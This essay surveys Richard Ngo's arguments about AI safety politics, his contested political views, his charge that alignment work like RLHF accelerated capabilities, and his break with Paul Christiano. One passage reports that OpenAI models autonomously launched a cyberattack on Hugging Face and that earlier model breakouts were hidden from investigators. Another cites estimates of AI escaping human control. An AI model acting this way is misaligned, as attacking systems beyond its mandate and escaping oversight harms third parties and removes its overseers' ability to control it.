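Ngo predicted in the talk that "the more powerful AI gets, the more everyone just becomes an AI safety person". He said this had begun with far-sighted researchers like Geoffrey Hinton and would spread through machine learning and then the US government. He also feared that the safety camp would split along party lines, and that perhaps half of it would do harm without anyone knowing which half. One commenter warned against relying on the first prediction, because AI might begin to improve itself too quickly for the public to catch up.

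The public has moved a long way in the direction Ngo expected. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) observes that this time talk of human extinction reached the mass public, because AI's achievements and accidents that year had already made people uneasy. Ngo's thread had predicted much this kind of shock.

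A national poll by the AP-NORC Center followed in October, with results presented in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of American adults described the pace of AI development as "too fast", 27% as "about right" and 8% as "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China.

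These figures don't mean that 64% of Americans are "AI safety people" in Ngo's sense. Roughly as many respondents wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control, and a truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed was worried about his job. The government has not followed public opinion. President Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown, including those from some leaders of AI companies, citing China. That fits Ngo's worry about a locked-in view of China better than his forecast that concern would spread steadily through Washington.

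The partisan split Ngo described has not appeared among voters. The poll found concern in both parties about the pace of AI, and few respondents thought either party handled the issue better, although 67% disapproved of Trump's record on AI. But its questions did not cover whether people feared anarchy or concentrated power more, and a voter with either fear could want AI under human control. The split could still appear once politicians propose specific remedies. A LessWrong commenter expected AI safety to become partisan by 2028 whatever the community did, and recommended passing bipartisan bills quietly before then.

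### Three ideas from the right

In July 2025 Ngo went further and argued that right-wing politics was best equipped to deal with AGI. He set out three positions he considered badly underrated.

He took the first from the philosopher Nathan Cofnas, who claims that left-wing egalitarianism dominates intellectual life only because of a taboo on discussing differences in cognitive ability between groups. Ngo agreed and treated such differences as real, without offering evidence. Claims of innate differences in intelligence between racial groups are heavily contested, and many scientists regard them as pseudoscience. Ngo himself argued that existing differences would look tiny compared with future ones between ordinary humans and people with brain implants, genetically engineered people, or AIs, so societies would have to be designed to work without equality of ability. He suggested calling this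 view "asymmetrist".

One critic replied that black people are the most genetically diverse group, so skin colour is a poor guide to shared biology, and found it suspicious that privileged groups in rich countries happen to score best. The critic also thought Cofnas was unnecessary to the argument, because the left has always known that tools and capital make some people more powerful and disagrees about how to share the proceeds. Cofnas does seem unnecessary, since a gap between humans and AIs would raise Ngo's problem even if every human group had identical abilities.

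Ngo's second position was protectionism. A small country that opens its markets to a much larger one gets richer at first, but may then be unable to stop the larger one from gaining power over it. He argued that the whole human economy will soon be in the small country's position, facing companies run by AIs. He concluded that countries should keep those companies within reach of their own laws and accept slower growth, since AI will make people much richer anyway. He thought the United States and China could together deter everyone else, if they trusted each other. Critics answered that slower growth is safe only if everyone slows down, citing Qing China, which restricted trade and was later dominated by much smaller industrial nations.

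The third position, national conservatism, holds that a government should look after a particular group of people with a shared history. Ngo's reason for supporting it was that a country can succeed even if its citizens end up worse off. A fully automated state, for example, could flourish without benefiting any human inside it. He thought China's government got this principle right, though he did not want the West to copy its censorship.

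Several commenters preferred liberalism because they thought only a system that protects individual rights could bring lasting agreement between people who disagree. Others replied that liberalism has worked partly because states and employers need people's labour, a need AGI may end. One feared that an America devoted to its own citizens might use AGI with "apocalyptic consequences" for everyone else. Another pointed out that coping with AGI would require large-scale redistribution, which right-wing parties in practice usually oppose. In his post, Ngo gives a reason to put citizens ahead of national power, but a social democrat could accept it too.

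That October Ngo and the writer Samo Burja released the *21st century civilization curriculum*, an eleven-section reading list with weekly discussion groups. Its introduction describes a continual decline in many aspects of Western civilisation. Ngo has said it covers racial IQ differences, "anti-white racism" and the feminisation of academia, and also includes rationalist essays and material inspired by the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan.

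### The withdrawn job offer

In 2026 Ngo lost a job offer partly because of the curriculum. Resolution, a new alignment organisation first called Sequent, had offered him a job as a staff research scientist in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason. By his account, he signed the offer and then told co-founder Jesse Hoogland that he would like to run the next round of the curriculum before he started, so that nobody would mistake it for Resolution's work. At their next meeting, Hoogland and another co-founder, Daniel Murfet, told him that they wanted to withdraw the offer.

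Ngo said his tweets were more of a concern to a third founder, Geoffrey Irving. Irving hoped to recruit academics new to alignment and worried that they would stay away. He said he would have done the same over equivalent left-wing opinions. Ngo did not get the sense that any particular recruit had objected. This account of the founders' reasons comes from Ngo's description of private conversations.

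Ngo gave Resolution credit for having made the offer at all, but thought the withdrawal was wrong ethically and strategically. He believes the same principles govern agents at every scale, and that politics and economics can therefore inform technical alignment. He had told the founders that colonialism was probably the best example of more capable groups disempowering less capable ones, and that fear of discussing such history honestly kept arguments about AI vague. He also thought a right-winger on the staff would help with the Trump administration. He concluded that he could not in good conscience recommend working there.

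Resolution had practical reasons to care about recruitment. It aimed to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, and $52 million of its grant depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. One commenter argued that an organisation can value Ngo's ideas and still reasonably decline to hire him if other good researchers would have fair grounds to distrust him and no chance to get to know him first. Another, who had looked through Ngo's recent Twitter activity, listed reposts about the "Great Replacement", a far-right theory about immigration, reposts in support of "race realism", and a repost from an account called Department of Deportations about sex crimes by non-white offenders.

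Raemon said Ngo's politics sometimes put him off, but he thought that people who do original work need colleagues with uncomfortable ideas, and that a culture with no room for Ngo would exclude roughly half of Americans. Someone replied that it would exclude at most a tenth of Resolution's likely candidates, because AI researchers lean left. Habryka disagreed with some of Ngo's views but saw no strong case that they were morally reprehensible, and thought that refusing to work with so large a share of the population would have serious downsides.

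The longest argument was about the Department of Deportations account, which Ngo had reposted. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter, objected more to the account's cruelty and racial animus than to its support for deportation. Ngo said he had reposted it only once and had not known what its other posts were like. He agreed that its posts were distasteful and often exaggerated, but he thought many contained "a kernel of important truth" and declined to call them reprehensible. He argued that people now use liberal norms selectively to serve an illiberal left, and he did not want to take part in that.

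A commenter saw a tension between this stance and Ngo's own warnings about polarisation and about pessimization, his term for pushing the world away from one's stated goal. Ngo answered that declining to condemn something is a form of inaction, which is usually safer. The commenter replied that refusing at length, in public, is itself an action and looks like taking a side. Ngo largely accepted this, calling his first reply defensive and a mistake, and said he should have spoken up more about corruption under Trump. He was less willing to accept the usual advice to be more careful, which he thought could be used to suppress almost any new idea.

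## The charge that AI safety advanced what it meant to prevent

In the summer of 2026, Ngo began a retrospective of the alignment field, planned as five posts under the title "What just happened?". He says the field set out to advance alignment research faster than capabilities research but became one of the strongest forces behind capabilities, an outcome he calls pessimization.

Ngo thinks nobody can reliably work out whether faster progress had made the world worse, so he did not claim to know. He argued that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they say they want should not be trusted with great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them accountable. He still thought alignment researchers took their effect on the world more seriously than any other group of their size, which gave him hope that some would learn from the episode.

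The first post covers early funding. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. In exchange for the OpenAI grant, Holden Karnofsky, who led the funder's turn to AI safety, got a seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI had announced pledges of a billion dollars, so the grant looked like a marginal 3% addition. According to press reports, only $133 million of the pledges arrived, and Ngo calculated that Open Philanthropy had supplied over a fifth of all the charitable money OpenAI ever received. He calls this pattern "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people who consider an outcome inevitable assume their own contribution hardly matters and so end up doing much to bring it about.

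### Easy arguments and a reluctance to criticise

In the second post, *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), he offers two explanations, one about individuals and one about the group.

Justifying a project by its consequences means comparing the world with one where the project never happened. People can imagine many such worlds, so someone who badly wants to do the project can settle on one that makes it look good. Ngo thought aims like "buying more time for alignment work later" made this even easier. He did not think most people were lying. He thought they wanted to do something that felt important, and the most influential work came with money, prestige and closeness to power, which he said were a large part of why he had joined OpenAI.

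Colleagues could have challenged these arguments, but they were afraid to criticise powerful people in public, and they had a norm of treating bad behaviour as an honest mistake. As a result, nobody could establish openly who was fooling themselves and who was lying. While writing the post, Ngo reread an old essay by Adam Shimi on the field's silence about the AGI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

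Ngo calls the resulting research culture pragmatic alignment. Its members accept consequentialist arguments for building AI and almost never call out their misuse.

### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, saw it as a first step towards a more ambitious method called iterated amplification. The idea was that if a model that imitates a human is safe, people could combine many such models into a more capable system that was still safe. Ngo agrees with Yudkowsky that the hard part of the problem lies in how the models interact, and that this approach obscures it.

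According to Ngo, the engineering soon departed from the theory. Researchers first used human feedback to teach simple behaviours in toy environments, then applied it to language models, and eventually produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The theory relied on imitation being safe, but the researchers added reinforcement learning because it improved performance. Ngo found little in this work that a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done differently.

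Meanwhile John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was working on WebGPT, which let GPT models browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up, which persuaded several alignment researchers to join the project. A commenter who was at OpenAI at the time recalled telling everyone involved that this was obviously a poor reason. ChatGPT came directly from WebGPT. A researcher from the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the feedback training but dropped the unreliable browsing.

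ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano has since argued that human feedback was not very important to this, and that the effect would have been very similar had OpenAI used supervised learning, in which a model copies examples of good dialogue. Ngo answered by citing OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, which reported that human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. He also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which by his account was not trained with human feedback and produced "fairly unhinged" answers.

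The comparison is weaker than it looks. The announcement calls the larger model GPT-3, but Ngo, citing a chart in the accompanying paper, says it had already gone through supervised training. His case depends on that detail, because beating plain GPT-3 would not show how well supervised learning could have done. Beth Barnes suggested that the small model had probably learned to please those particular raters. Ngo found this plausible but did not think it changed much. Even if Ngo is right that feedback made a better chatbot, the public might have been nearly as excited by a somewhat worse one.

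A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supports Ngo more directly. Hassabis had expected the method to be too easy to work, but later concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." He was talking about Sparrow, a DeepMind system. Geoffrey Irving had led its development after moving from OpenAI, where he had worked on alignment. Ngo credits Irving with starting DeepMind's serious push into large language models. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, presented its first chatbot research as a laboratory for alignment.

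Ngo answered the usual excuse, that somebody else would have released a chatbot anyway, by saying that the people most likely to do so were also alignment researchers, who were telling themselves the same thing. He credited Anthropic with holding Claude back until after ChatGPT was out, but called the overall result a colossal failure of coordination.

### The overhang argument

People in the field had another reason to build sooner. An overhang is a buildup of something AI could use, such as computing power, that nobody is fully using. Once people do use it fully, capabilities may jump too quickly for anyone to react. Some researchers concluded that it was safer to use up the easy gains early. Christiano wrote that avoiding human feedback would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then face more abrupt change. He also thought it would be significantly better if a training run for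 transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because developers who already spend heavily have less room to scale up suddenly.

Ngo thinks the argument fails. Progress takes time, so people who start earlier will normally be further ahead later, and Christiano's own view that AI will gradually speed up AI research implies that early gains compound. The argument also needs some other bottleneck to slow progress later. Ngo jokingly called this a "bottleneck of the gaps", always whatever no safety person has started working on yet, because safety advocates had found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment, public understanding and even visas for AI researchers.

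The last candidate was hardware. Ngo noted that AI investment made up 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, which suggests that money can loosen that limit too. Many safety researchers also now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AIs improve their own algorithms very quickly without needing many more chips. Ngo doesn't expect one, but if those researchers are right, work that people justified as using up spare hardware has brought the singularity closer.

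Ngo had also seen how convenient the argument could be. In 2022 or 2023, Sam Altman told him that faster algorithmic progress would relieve a compute overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would add to the overhang Altman had said he was worried about.

One commenter defended a more careful version of the overhang argument, saying that the speed of AI progress after a given level matters, whatever the date. If nearly dangerous systems arrived four years earlier, the world would have fewer chips, so the next advances would come more slowly. Researchers and governments would then have more months to study those systems and respond. Ngo's objection that early starters end up further ahead does not answer this argument, but his other objections do, at least partly, because the extra months depend on chips staying scarce and on progress needing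 them. Another commenter, who used to find the overhang argument extremely convincing, now doubted that a four-year delay to language models would have made later progress much faster. Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic and defended much of the work Ngo criticised, agreed that the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect.

### Whether the field made things worse

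Some readers thought the outcome Ngo blamed on bad strategy was bad luck. Capabilities may have been easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak, and anyone who persuaded the world that AGI mattered would inevitably persuade some people to race to build it. If so, perhaps no available strategy would have produced a much better ratio of alignment to capabilities progress, and it is unclear that anyone made a mistake. Another reader suggested that if everyone worried about extinction had stayed away from AI, Google, Facebook and the universities would have continued more slowly, and campaigners would now face company leaders who had never acknowledged any danger.

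Marks made the most detailed case against the charge. He said that he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place, so if they had turned out badly, he ought to change his own career. But he was not convinced that they had turned out badly. He argued that today's AIs could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, that they write out something close to their reasoning in ordinary language that people can monitor, and that they help with tasks whose results nobody can score automatically. Marks thought alignment research had probably contributed to all this. He considered it basically inevitable that such research would also make AI more commercially valuable, since many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment problems. He also defended starting with human feedback, because researchers can't tell whether a complicated method works until they have tried the simple one.

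Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of this to luck. He compared the field to people who foresee the First World War and work on more accurate weapons to spare civilians. Each improvement is defensible, yet the weapons attract huge investment, and soon nobody can tell those trying to prevent the war from those making excuses. Marks liked the comparison less when it described companies trying to beat each other. He said that was not the purpose of his work, and Ngo accepted this.

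A commenter pressed Ngo for evidence that people were rationalising, which would normally require an estimate of the costs and benefits showing that an honest accounting came out against them. Ngo said he couldn't provide one. He relied on signs of skewed reasoning, such as the first version of Christiano's retrospective on human feedback not mentioning ChatGPT. He wanted the community to treat appeals to hard-to-check counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless the speaker had shown a lot of integrity. The commenter thought this would rule out too many good plans and preferred that people keep doing their honest best.

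One reader took "pessimization" to mean leaving things worse than if one had done nothing, and thought the safety community as a whole had improved alignment at any given level of capability. Ngo uses the word more loosely, for pressure in the wrong direction. The history of ChatGPT is decent evidence that particular people and projects applied such pressure, but it does not establish that the world would be safer if the AI safety field had never existed.

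A commenter told Ngo that Yudkowsky, a critic of OpenAI, had praised one of its early papers on human feedback. Another clarified that Yudkowsky had liked the way the researchers measured how their method broke down under too much optimisation. Ngo said this moved him a bit towards thinking that the research "was a reasonable bet at the time" and only looks bad in hindsight.

Several readers thought Anthropic's existence might outweigh the harm, because the world now has a leading AI company that worries about an AI takeover, probably does more alignment research than a replacement would, and might support a pause. Ngo feared a circular argument. He could imagine Anthropic's leaders deciding they were too altruistic to lose ground and so refusing to sacrifice much for a pause, which would delay the benefit that had justified the company. He said scientific breakthroughs on alignment would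 make him feel significantly better about it.

Wei Dai, an early contributor to the rationalist community, objected to Ngo's praise for MIRI. Ngo had faulted Open Philanthropy for giving it so little. Dai replied that MIRI had itself planned to build a self-improving AI, with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher, and that more money in 2016 would have paid for the attempt. He blamed the field's errors on people being bad at strategy and philosophy in general. When Ngo asked for a source, Dai cited MIRI's plans from around 2013, the lack of a clear retraction for years afterwards, and what a former employee had told him about recruitment for a serious push towards AGI. Ngo answered that the plan "failed gracefully", because MIRI meant to solve the theory before spending money and computing power on systems nobody understood.

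That difference is real, and MIRI's research did much less to speed up AI than OpenAI's. But the difference is in how much harm the plan did. In 2024 Ngo described MIRI as accumulating power on a promise to use it well, which is close to his later criticism of the AGI companies.

### Norms, and what they can't do

*What just happened?* ends with suggestions for improvement. Ngo wants people to be as suspicious of claims about marginal impact as they would be of an investor who promises to ride a bubble and sell before it bursts. He wants them to choose as though they were deciding for many others too, because people copy each other and the field's norms depend on what its members do. That would make it harder to join a dangerous company to reduce its harm, or to race "because we're the good guys". He also wants people to say publicly which beliefs their big decisions depend on, and to admit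 when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. He argues that if Dario Amodei had announced an intention not to push the frontier of capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when Anthropic began to do so.

Ngo thinks integrity sometimes requires giving up money, prestige or power. He praised MIRI for keeping research private when it might have advanced capabilities, and contrasted this with Amodei's publication of OpenAI's "scaling laws" paper, which helped convince academics that models would keep improving as they got bigger. He retracted the criticism after readers pointed him to evidence that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months.

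Jan Kulveit, who belongs to a research group in Prague, thought Ngo underestimated how much people lose by holding back. In early 2023 his group discussed ways to make language models more capable, including giving them room to write out their thinking. The group published nothing and went back to theory. It got almost no credit for this, and for some time struggled to keep people and raise money. Kulveit noted that the people the community admires for their integrity had often joined OpenAI and later left, and that someone wiser who never joined would have had trouble getting noticed. Ngo agreed that readers should be more sceptical of him because he had gained money and prestige from OpenAI. He replied that he was mainly writing for a small number of people who could live by such standards, and that communities willing to credit restraint would achieve more in the long run.

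Other critics doubted that virtues are any harder than consequentialism to interpret in self-serving ways. People who agree that integrity matters still disagree about whether honesty only forbids lying or also requires volunteering every important fact, and each can pick the version that suits them. A commenter answered that once a community has settled on a set of virtues, switching becomes difficult and conspicuous, whereas a consequentialist can always say that the evidence has changed. This seems right, but only for a community that has already agreed on its virtues, and Ngo's does not yet exist.

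Another reply agreed with Ngo's diagnosis but not his remedy. It argued that the field had failed because it was naive about politics, and that Ngo was repeating the error by retreating into better intellectual norms just as governments were becoming willing to act. Safety advocates should instead learn from people who regulate nuclear power, biotechnology and financial risk, and promote enforceable rules to politicians and insurers. The reply said that even a flawed regulator has more influence than an admirable blog post. It still supported having an intellectual wing with high standards, alongside others that work with money and politics.

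*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether the community was ever strong enough to do what Ngo wanted. OpenAI's board failed to remove Altman despite having the formal authority. A promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind not to race would also have left out rivals such as xAI, whose Grok 4 in July 2025 roughly matched o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on an index of capabilities. On this view, holding leaders accountable might only have shown how little power their critics had.

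Ngo has said he does not object to people gaining power because they care about alignment, provided they do so openly and have the integrity to match. He also thinks the present community is too confused to steer, so he would rather build a smaller group that can think clearly and let it grow. That explains why he puts norms first, but it does not address who will write the laws in the meantime.

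### The break with Christiano

The dispute soon became personal. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI announced a new role for Christiano, who had been working for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join the boards of both OpenAI and its non-profit. More precisely, according to the announcement by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, he has a seat on the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. One commenter quoted an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the committee halt the release of a model. Another pointed out that most of the danger comes from training models and using them internally, before any release.

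In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and improve too quickly for people to keep control. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but warned that these numbers expressed his beliefs only roughly. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He was joining the board because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly, and he called the move "not an endorsement or criticism" of the company's safety practices.

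The next day Ngo posted that he was "sad and disappointed". He could not find any critical comments about OpenAI from Christiano's first period there. The appointment came only weeks after OpenAI models had autonomously launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and days after news that OpenAI had hidden details of earlier breakouts from outside investigators. Ngo expected Christiano mainly to help the company deflect criticism unless he committed to openness and showed that he was willing to be fired for it. Ngo also complained that Christiano had expressed only excitement about OpenAI. This is unfair to Christiano's longer statement, which names OpenAI among the companies that are falling short.

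Ngo also criticized himself, admitting that he had feared OpenAI's executives and had often made excuses for conduct that contradicted the company's stated mission. He recalled that when the board tried to fire Altman in 2023, several senior safety researchers pushed to bring Altman back because they were scared of losing their influence. In the discussion of his series, Ngo told readers not to give him much credit for leaving, since his main reason was that OpenAI had dissolved the team he worked with and he would have had much less research freedom if he stayed.

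He then resigned his membership of Constellation, an office shared by several safety organisations, including Redwood Research, METR and Christiano's own Alignment Research Center. Ngo considered Christiano the biggest influence on Constellation's strategy and the closest thing to a leader of the pragmatic cluster. He had cut an outright condemnation of Christiano from his draft because he still thought him far more morally serious than the executives and capabilities researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic.

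One commenter doubted that Christiano was still so influential, since he had largely stopped writing in public when he joined the government. The same commenter thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to give up their public voice to work inside powerful institutions, while others stay independent. A second commenter thought the role was defensible and trusted Christiano to resign and explain why if necessary. Readers then noticed that he had never publicly mentioned signing a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2021. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement, gave a long explanation, and said that he no longer held any OpenAI shares. The second commenter found this reasonable. By Ngo's standards, though, Christiano's statement omits an important detail, which is what OpenAI would have to do, or fail to do, for him to leave.
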